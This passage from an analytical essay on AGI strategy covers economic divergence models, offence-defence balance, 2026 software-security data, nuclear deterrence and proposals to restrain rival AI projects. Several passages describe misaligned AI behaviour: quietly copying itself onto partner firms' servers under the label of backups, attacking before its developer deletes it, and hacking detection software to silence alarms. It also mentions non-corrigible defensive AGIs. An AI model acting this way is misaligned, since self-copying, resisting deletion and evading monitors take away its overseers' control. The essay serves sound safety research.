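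A bloc trying to outgrow the rest of the world may also struggle to recruit members, because they may foresee being left behind in the same way later. If 51 out of 100 people with equal wealth join forces and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology or a credible promise not to divide again could overcome this problem, and that a single country faces less risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

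A company would find it much harder to outgrow the world than a country would. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month lead would have to double its machinery every month to pass that total, reaching $512 trillion. He estimated that soon after AGI arrived, capital would take about a year to double. He later decided that an AI produced by a software intelligence explosion might double it faster, but still thought a company was unlikely to succeed.

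A lead in economic growth would not last forever, because the leader would eventually run out of new technologies to discover and the others would catch up. But Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### How fast would discoveries spread?

The obstacle Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of technology to rivals, which helped Japan and later China to grow faster than the United States for decades. Copying has been quick in AI too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, it published a graph of performance against the computing power used for reasoning. Davidson says the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals who can buy a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

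He also expects American companies to spread the technology on purpose. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would make the most money by helping manufacturers in countries like Germany use their plants to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

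Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if its government made a large, well-organised effort to stop such sales, at the expense of its own companies. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, as might an American-led bloc that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Gradual progress doesn't prevent either, but in both cases a decisive lead requires a political decision as well as good technology.

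Kokotajlo disagreed about diffusion. He had already argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times as fast merely because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. If engineers take a year to dissect and copy a new product, and the country that designed it is progressing 100 times as fast as today, the copy will be a century behind at today's rate of progress. He added that leaks would become rarer as AIs replaced human researchers, because fewer people would know the secrets.

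Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying by about as much, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo was thinking of followers trying to copy a superintelligence's products without comparable help, whereas Davidson assumed they had AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson accepted that if the followers' AI was six months behind during a very fast software explosion, reverse engineering could well be too slow. But once software progress slowed, the followers would soon have equally good AI, and they might still have years to catch up in building factories and robots.

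This favours the critics of *AGI Ruin* in the kind of takeoff they expect, where followers have good AIs they can use to copy the leader. Kokotajlo's reply is strongest when the leader keeps its best AI to itself and has much better systems than the followers, who would then experience something close to a fast takeoff.

A follower can also steal the AI model itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI developers' current security can't stop the best-equipped states from taking a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A follower with enough skill could catch up at any time, which makes a huge lead in capability unlikely. The follower would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and researchers able to improve it. The paper also predicts that states will consider sabotage and physical attacks if they fear that a rival's AI will make them subservient.

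Even a lead that lasts until the end of a race is useful only if the winner can use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and catches up partly through diffusion. In the baseline version, the danger from both countries' AI ends as soon as one country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because that country intervenes defensively. The paper states that this is an assumption, not a result. The assumption gives the winner something like the power to stop rivals, but the paper does not examine whether a small lead would provide that power.

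### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, models both the forces that widen a lead and the forces that close it. The model follows a leading bloc and a following bloc after the leader has had a head start in AGI. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which feedback keeps widening the gap, so that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful length of time.

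In the simplest version, both blocs have enough chips and investors respond quickly to new opportunities. There are then two gaps to follow. The technology gap, *x*, compares how good the two blocs' technology is, and the deployment gap, *z*, compares how much work they have AI doing. Sytsma measures both as logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. After the head start ends, the gaps change as follows:

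yearly change in *x* = β × *z* − *d*₁ × *x*

yearly change in *z* = ρ × *x* − *d*₂ × *z*

The number β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, since wide use produces data and experience that help to improve the technology. The number ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The damping rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ measure how quickly the gaps would close by themselves, as the follower copies the leader's technology and adopts AI in the same ways. (Sytsma writes the damping rates as negative numbers, but the equations are the same.)

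To see when a lead grows, suppose the leader somehow keeps a deployment gap of 1. Learning widens the technology gap and copying narrows it, until it settles at β/*d*₁. A technology gap of that size would in turn support a deployment gap of ρ/*d*₂ times as much. The whole loop has then multiplied the deployment gap by βρ/(*d*₁*d*₂). If this is more than one, each round leaves the leader further ahead, so when both damping rates are positive, the condition for divergence is

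β × ρ > *d*₁ × *d*₂

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures. In one, AI progress reaches a "scaling wall" and followers catch up quickly. Both damping rates are 0.25, and the feedbacks β and ρ are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the damping rates (0.0625), so the lead disappears. In another, which he calls a development flywheel, both damping rates are 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9. The product of the feedbacks (0.81) is larger than the product of the damping rates (0.04), so the lead grows.

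In each case in the table, the leader starts 28 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes it 65 per cent richer. The calculations use only the two equations above and assume no shortage of chips.

| Years after the head start | Leader's income relative to the follower's, scaling wall | Leader's income relative to the follower's, development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
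| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 59 |

In the second case, technology spreads to the follower fairly quickly and AI doesn't improve itself. The leader gets ahead because it learns more from its wide use of AI than the follower can copy. The 59 shouldn't be taken literally, since β and ρ are close to the highest values Sytsma considers and nothing in these two equations limits the gap.

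In practice, a leader expanding this quickly would run out of chips. Sytsma adds a third equation for the hardware gap, which widens when the richer bloc invests part of its extra income in chips and data centres. A chip shortage slows the leader but doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up. With the flywheel values and Sytsma's figure for reinvestment, the gap still widens after chips become the limit, though its logarithm grows by about 15 per cent a year instead of 70. In what Sytsma calls a hardware moat, the leader's income pays for chips, the chips let it use more AI, and the experience of using AI improves its technology and raises its income again.

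A technology gap can also directly cause itself to widen, which corresponds to a negative value of *d*₁ and is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. Keeping ideas secret isn't enough to produce this. In Kokotajlo's example of two projects that publish nothing, the leader always has the same multiple of its rival's ideas, so the gap as Sytsma defines it stays constant. The gap widens only if being ahead makes the leader's knowledge grow at a higher percentage rate, as in Davidson's formula for economic growth.

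### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma counted how often the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower.

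| Head start | Investment | Lead tends to fade | Lead tends to grow, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead tended to grow, but it made a hundredfold gap within 20 years more likely. "Divergence" is too strong a word for the runs in the fourth column, where the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer at the end.

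In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of them, the technology gap was self-reinforcing. The hardware moat caused 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel caused only 2, because a bloc that expands fast enough to start the flywheel soon runs short of chips.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *d*₁ evenly between −0.50 and 0.30, so five-eighths of its range is negative. With his other ranges, a negative *d*₁ always makes the lead grow, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge whatever else he drew. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 reached a hundredfold gap, about one in eighteen.

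The most extreme value, −0.50, comes from an estimate of how much a software intelligence explosion would favour the leader. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast as its recent rate. He assumes that half of this progress counts towards the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting advantage after the follower has copied what it can. If only a tenth remained, the most extreme value would be about −0.2, and two-fifths of the range would be negative instead of five-eighths. How often the simulations end in dominance therefore depends heavily on the assumption about how much the follower can copy.

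Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy he considered combined tight controls on advanced chips with other measures that slow the leader's research and investment. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12 per cent of the cases with one. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully later.

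The model assumes that every AI does what its operators want and that nobody uses one to cause a catastrophe. It tracks income rather than military strength, and it has only two blocs, with no alliances or third parties. It can't show whether a rich leader could stop a careless rival, or what would happen if the leader's own AIs turned against it.

Sytsma's main finding is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for economic dominance. This weakens one inference that critics of *AGI Ruin* might make, since a bloc could come to dominate the world even if AI never improved itself explosively and discoveries kept spreading. But this outcome was rare in the simulations and took a long time. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the report's plain-language summary, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without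 one.

A bloc that takes 14 years to become dominant would be far too late to stop Yudkowsky's careless rival, which is only six months behind. The bloc's growing wealth could help control AI in the long run, but other measures would have to prevent a catastrophe until then.

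## Can many aligned systems defend against a misaligned one?

If nobody can stop a careless rival in time, everyone else has to withstand whatever it builds. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook AI Research, has argued that good people will use powerful good AIs to stop bad people from making bad ones. This requires somebody to know how to align a powerful AI. Even if most of the world's AIs are aligned and takeoff is gradual with no leader, a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

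### Why good AIs might fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) concluded that even powerful good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, and the good AGIs may not have enough resources. Protecting the world may also require preventing bad AGIs from being created.

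Tyre made the usual argument that attack is easier because a defender must be ready for every method, while an attacker needs only one that works. Perfect computer security, for example, would not stop a disease that spreads from person to person.

The powers that make an AI a good defender also make it dangerous if its developers have misjudged it. Suppose an attack on the electricity grid takes ten minutes. An AI could respond in time only if it already had permission to take over power stations without asking anyone. Sensible operators would hesitate to give any AI that permission. Years of good behaviour would reassure them somewhat, but they would not have seen how the AI behaves with this power.

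An AI that obeys its owners also has to stay within the law, since the owners are liable for what it does. What it may do to stop another AI depends on who operates it.

| Operator | What its AI could lawfully do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its customers' computers | Little authority over anyone else's computers |
| Police | Shut down an AI that is breaking the law | Can act only in its own country, and only against a crime |
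| Army | Act against an AI abroad | The other country may treat this as an act of war |
| Secret service | Act covertly, at home or abroad | Discovery could start a conflict |

A rogue AI can ignore all of these limits. It can copy itself onto other people's servers and pay human helpers with stolen money. It might also gain a great deal of influence by persuasion alone, which would give the police no crime to act on. Its owner may refuse to let anyone shut it down, because he doesn't believe it is dangerous or because he wants it to take over. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but citizens would then have to live with those more powerful AIs.

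Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only feasible solution may be an extreme measure, and he considers three:

- forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI
- defending the world with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they don't let people correct them or switch them off
- building a massive defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe

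He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these measures, because safe AGIs with enough power are hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and a measure carried out imperfectly could itself be disastrous.

Forcibly preventing every AGI would take at least as much power as Yudkowsky's pivotal act, because it would also require stopping developers whose AGIs are aligned. A friendly AGI that nobody can switch off could respond to an attack without waiting for permission, but nobody could repair it if its alignment turned out to be flawed. A defence system built after a catastrophe would probably have public support, but it would help only if enough people and industry survived to build it.

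### What the defenders have

The defenders' greatest advantage in a gradual takeoff is that they start out owning most of the chips, money and factories, and can use them openly. They can hire staff, warn the public and ask the authorities for help. A rogue AI has to hide and run on whatever hardware it can rent or steal. If AIs need a lot of hardware to be dangerous, large aligned systems in secure data centres could do far more thinking than a rogue AI and could act as a kind of police force. But estimates of how much hardware an AGI needs differ by a factor of about a thousand. If the low estimates are right, a rogue AI could hide almost anywhere, and it would probably have human accomplices, whether willing, deceived or blackmailed.

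Defenders can often act first as well. The developer of a new model can use it to look for weaknesses in the world's software before anyone else has a model as good. Aligned AIs may also have already taken most of the legal opportunities to make money, which are part of what Christiano calls "free energy".

A misaligned AI may not have time to prepare, either. If its developer replaces models every few months, the AI may have to attack before it is ready or lose its chance. An early attack would probably fail and would warn everyone else. But an AI that expects its developer to delete it has little to lose by attacking, so there could be more attacks, each with a smaller chance of success.

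Defences can also back each other up, so other safeguards can catch a misaligned AI that alignment tests miss. Suppose an AI that runs warehouses for a large company passes every alignment test but secretly wants more control over the network. It starts copying itself onto partner firms' computers and calls the copies backups. A security agency notices unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the AI is using far too much computing power for its job. People compare the two reports and disconnect the AI before it can do more.

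How much protection many aligned systems give depends on how many defences each kind of attack has to pass. If an attack through computer networks meets four independent defences, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If an attack by another route meets only two, and each stops 80 per cent, one in 25 succeeds. An intelligent attacker will choose the second route, so more work on network security would hardly make anyone safer. These odds also hold only if the defences fail independently, which they wouldn't if most of them relied on copies of one flawed model.

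### How far 99 per cent of the resources goes

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. Aligned systems and their owners have 99, and a misaligned AI has 1 and uses all of it to attack. If blocking an attack takes 10 times the resources used to launch it, the defenders need 10 units. If it takes 1,000 times as much, they need 1,000 units, about ten times what they have.

| Cost advantage of attack | Units needed to block the attack | Defenders spend all 99 units | Defenders spend a tenth, or 9.9 units |
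|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | They block everything and have 89 units left | They block 99% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | They block 10% | They block 1% |

The defenders can block the whole attack only if the ratio of their resources to the attacker's is at least as large as the number of units needed to stop one unit of attack. With 99 units against 1, they can block an attack even if each unit of it takes 99 units to stop, but only by using everything they have. The last column, in which they use only part of their resources, is more realistic because people also need food and housing. In that case, even if each unit of attack takes only ten units to stop, 1 per cent of the attack gets through, which may or may not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

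The outcome also depends on whether one defence can protect many targets. If the defenders have to protect ten targets separately against the full attack, a tenfold advantage for the attacker means they need 100 units, one more than they have. Software is easier to defend in this respect because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every computer that runs the program.

A share of 1 per cent is very large for a rogue AI. Davidson put the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so 1 per cent of it would be $4 trillion. If the AI controls only $40 billion, and defence takes 1,000 times as much capital as attack, the defenders can block its attack with $40 trillion, about a tenth of what they have. They can therefore make up for an attacker's advantage by limiting the resources that dangerous AIs control, for example by finding their chips and disconnecting them.

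But the cheaper attack becomes, the smaller the defenders have to keep any misaligned AI. If attack is a million times cheaper than defence, an AI with more than about $400 million is too strong for the defenders even if they spend everything. They would have to watch every large company and data centre in the world and shut some of them down, which requires something close to the power to stop rivals.

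Nobody knows what the ratio will be. Maxwell Tabarrok used several kinds of data to argue that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, even when technology does. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to his essay, agrees that the balance is a crux in the debate about whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned AGI. The historical record gives some reason to doubt that attacking will suddenly take a million times fewer resources. It is weaker evidence about a period when AIs invent many new technologies within a few years, since a single exception might be enough for an attacker to win.

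### An "AI defense system"

The phrase "pivotal act" describes this kind of protection badly because it suggests one actor and one event. It makes most sense in a fast takeoff, when the first powerful AI's actions may determine the future. It also tends to start political arguments about melting other people's chips. An alternative term is "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI. Such a system could consist of one AI or thousands, belong to companies or governments, and operate for decades.

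The new term still implies, as Yudkowsky concluded, that aligning a weak AI would not be enough, because alignment has to succeed on an AI capable enough to be useful in such a system. But it doesn't require one AI to be able to overpower every other project. How capable the defensive AIs have to be depends on the offence-defence balance. If defence takes 10 times the resources of attack, AIs about as capable as the attacker may be enough, as long as they have most of the resources. If it takes 1,000 times the resources, they may need to be much more capable, or to find hostile AIs very early.

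### Software security in 2026

Cybersecurity gives the best available evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because both were already using AI in 2026. Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

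Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number newly recorded. This ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, and it was still about 1.4 per cent in November. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3 per cent.

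If the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 per cent while the number of recorded flaws doubles, attackers exploit twice as many. The share can also mislead, since the number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks on software, does not calculate the share.

The number of flaws that attackers exploited is therefore a better measure. Cisco's security researchers found that it rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). By Google's count, the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

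| Count | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, from Hinton | Year to October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, from Greig | January to August 2026 | Doubled between January and August | Monthly rate up 67% on 2025 |

All three counts show more exploited flaws, but nothing like a collapse of computer security. They may understate the change, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after somebody publishes it. VulnCheck thinks it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

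Attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suspect that attackers find it easier to have AI study published flaws and repairs than to look for unknown flaws. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Four days after the flaw became public, a group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups were doing so within the week. When defenders publish a repair, they also show attackers where to look, so the repair protects only those who install it quickly.

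Keeping a flaw secret while somebody repairs it has also become harder. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it would give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it published the details. Its reason was that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The shorter period puts pressure on people who were already struggling to keep up.

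### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has found software flaws much faster than developers have fixed them. The project began in April 2026 and gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Seven months later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that developers had fixed only 217 of the thousands of flaws Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's public ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

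This makes the programme look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that developers had released repairs for 629 of the flaws. Many had fixed a flaw without answering the report, so the ledger missed those repairs. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, so developers had repaired about one in eight. The ledger also leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's sharp tone.

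Still, the AI was finding possible flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic called human review the bottleneck. Some reports also wasted developers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because the supposed flaws were not security problems.

Companies with more staff did better. Before June 2026, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month. According to Hinton, it published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and attackers were known to have exploited four of these flaws in total. A large company can evidently learn to fix more than ten times as many flaws a month within a few months. But much of the world's software depends on small groups that can't speed up this much unless AI also takes over the checking and repairing.

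Yudkowsky argued that no weak and safe use of AI would prevent a catastrophe. Repairing software is one of the best candidates for a counterexample, and the results so far are mixed. AI has made up for the shortage of people who can find flaws, but a shortage of people who can fix them now limits repairs. The Talos researchers expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If it does, defenders could catch up, as long as the new code that people and AIs are writing has fewer flaws than the old.

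VulnCheck concludes that, for now, giving advanced models to defenders probably helps them more than it helps attackers. That is a fair reading of the totals, but most of today's attackers are criminals and spies who want money or information. They need only a few flaws to get it, so they leave most alone. An AI trying to disable a country's infrastructure might use thousands at once. Defenders also had the strongest models first, an advantage that lasts only until attackers have models as good.

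### A flaw that most websites share

A flaw in software that most websites share would be a harder test for defenders. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a widely used programming language, and news of it leaks before a fix is ready. Attackers might exploit it within a few days, as they did with BeyondTrust's software.

The websites' owners could take them partly offline until they had installed the repair. A news organisation can tolerate a partial outage for a few days, but a hospital or power company often can't.

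The defenders would be much worse off if a hostile AI found the flaw first and kept it secret, because it could then attack millions of websites before anyone had written a fix. As more models become able to find such flaws, defenders will have to search sooner and more thoroughly to find them first.

### Why software is a weak guide to biology

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI hackers and AI virologists would both make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. But the defences against them have little in common. Developers can repair a flaw in a program, and every computer that installs the repair is then safe from that flaw. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system, so discovering a weakness in it may help attackers straight away, while defenders still need to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and get it to billions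 of people.

AI can speed up the design of a vaccine far more than the rest of this work. Suppose a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive and the number of infected people doubles every three days. One case could in theory become ten billion in that time, more than the world's population. In practice, people would stay at home and the spread would slow. If they stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about a thousand cases when the vaccine arrived. In this example, slowing the spread does far more good than getting the vaccine a few weeks earlier.

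Mistakes also do more harm in biology. The world got through 2026 although attackers exploited hundreds of software flaws, because most attacks did limited damage and the victims could restore their data from backups. Deaths from a biological attack can't be reversed. Stopping 98.6 per cent of attacks would be an excellent record in most areas of computing, but the remaining 1.4 per cent could be fatal if they were pandemics.

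Some software is closer to biology in this respect. Anthropic acknowledges that 30 or 45 days may not be enough to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, where installing new software is difficult. Programs that update themselves overnight are easy to fix, but defenders can't assume a hostile AI will attack only those.

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, which are harder to copy than a computer program and easier to notice. Companies that manufacture DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and health services can watch for unfamiliar diseases and keep factories ready to make treatments. These defenses don't require an AI that can overpower anyone, but they do have to be in place before the attack. Checking DNA orders also works only if nearly every supplier does it, since an attacker needs to find just one that doesn't.

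## How could rivals be restrained if nobody has a decisive lead?

Defence may require too many resources while no project can overpower the others. In Seth Herd's scenario, the owners of the first aligned AGI are in this position and must choose between a weak attempt to stop their rivals and no attempt at all.

A weak attempt to restrain a rival might gain the leader little. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo guessed that AI research would go about a third as fast with a tenth of the chips. Suppose the leader's AGI destroys nine-tenths of the chips of a rival six months behind. The rival would then need eighteen months to catch up instead of six, or less if it could replace the chips, so the leader would gain a year at most. It would also have attacked a company whose government may have nuclear weapons. It would have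 to attack again before the year was over, and the rival would be expecting it.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger country can force on another. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how far AI could change this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025. Deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike. When both sides have it, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which is stronger than on which will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over matters that Russia considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government.

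Lalwani described three ways to take away an enemy's second strike. A country could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation hopeless. AI might help with each. For example, it could search satellite images for missile launchers that move by road, or pick out the faint sound of a submarine in data from thousands of sensors.

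Suppose AI made a first strike 95 per cent effective. An enemy with 600 warheads would still have about 30, and might have many more if a submarine survived, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, its chance of sinking them all is about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of sinking all ten, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of sinking each one.

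The attacker also can't rehearse the strike against the real target. According to Winter-Levy, a president would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons because an AI system rated it as certain that every target had been found. The enemy can make the search harder with cheap methods, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

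A fast takeoff would weaken these protections, since states need time to adopt them. Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous progress might be invisible. If a country filled the ocean with new sensors, its enemies would notice and respond, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing data it already had. Still, a government that suddenly gained such an ability would need time to test it, rewrite its military plans and persuade itself to act. A gradual takeoff could also have dangerous periods if governments adapt more slowly than AI improves.

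Nuclear deterrence protects a state from conquest more reliably than it protects the state's data centres. Few governments would start a nuclear war over some damaged servers, so a country leading in AI might try to sabotage a rival's AI project gradually. This becomes riskier if the rival believes that losing its AI would also mean losing its independence. Deterrence makes rivals harder to stop without making their AI less dangerous, because a misaligned AI has no cities that retaliation could destroy and so is not restrained by the threat of it.

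### How governments would see a project with decisive power

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* points out that a company able to overpower everyone could dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. The company might intend only to restrict powerful computers, but governments would have only its word for that. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over secretly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond to the possibility.

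Christiano would rather seek the same restrictions through ordinary politics. He accepts that this is difficult, because governments have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clear and they had less to gain by cheating. A worldwide limit on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity. Anyone who prefers the pivotal act must be extremely confident that politics will fail, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

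This argument compares politics with a pivotal act, so it doesn't require politics to be likely to work. If a treaty has a 10 per cent chance of success and a pivotal act has a 1 per cent chance, people should work on the treaty even though it will probably fail. A company could support the treaty and keep a pivotal act in reserve, but that works only if the reserve plan does no harm in the meantime.

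### The harm done by planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, thinks that planning to stop rivals by force does a great deal of harm. A laboratory that intends to destroy everyone else's chips frightens the other laboratories, which then hurry to do the same first. It also has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' property and ignore national borders. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that one of these employees might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good.

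Critch had already argued against such intentions in an earlier post. He accepts that other projects would probably build an unsafe AGI if they were free to continue, but he argues that this doesn't mean the first project with a safe AGI has to stop them itself. Before it has AGI, that project will probably have developed other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

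This reply depends on a gradual takeoff, because people must see impressive weaker systems and have enough time to act on what they have seen. It also allows for force. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies being the ones planning to do it.

### Sharing the work among many institutions

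Critch still wants the world to change direction, but through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices could use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various governments installed them in their own countries.

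He expects the shared version to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to fear that one group is about to change everything. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, since so many parties would have to cooperate.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter suggested more generally that any practical route to a safe outcome may include steps outside the Overton window, even if many institutions take them together.

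Other readers found practical problems. One thought the pulse devices would in effect be missiles, and asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Another argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it and stop it raising the alarm.

Sharing a measure among many institutions reduces the number of parties who need coercing, though Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't remove the coercion. If thirty governments agree to inspect one another's data centres, they only have to pressure the countries that stay out, whereas a company acting alone would have to overpower all thirty.

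The range of politically acceptable policies can also change. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the request.

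### The *AI 2040* plan

The most detailed proposal for restraint by agreement is *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries increase the power of their AI slowly and safely.

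Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. He described five policies the United States could choose, listed here from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, so as to stay ahead | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage or military strikes | No |
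| A | Develops AI slowly under joint inspection | Yes |
| S | Stops | Yes |

Plan B is the closest to a pivotal act, except that a government carries it out instead of a company. Its most aggressive version means attacking a nuclear power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers one possible design for Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people kept the AI they already had.

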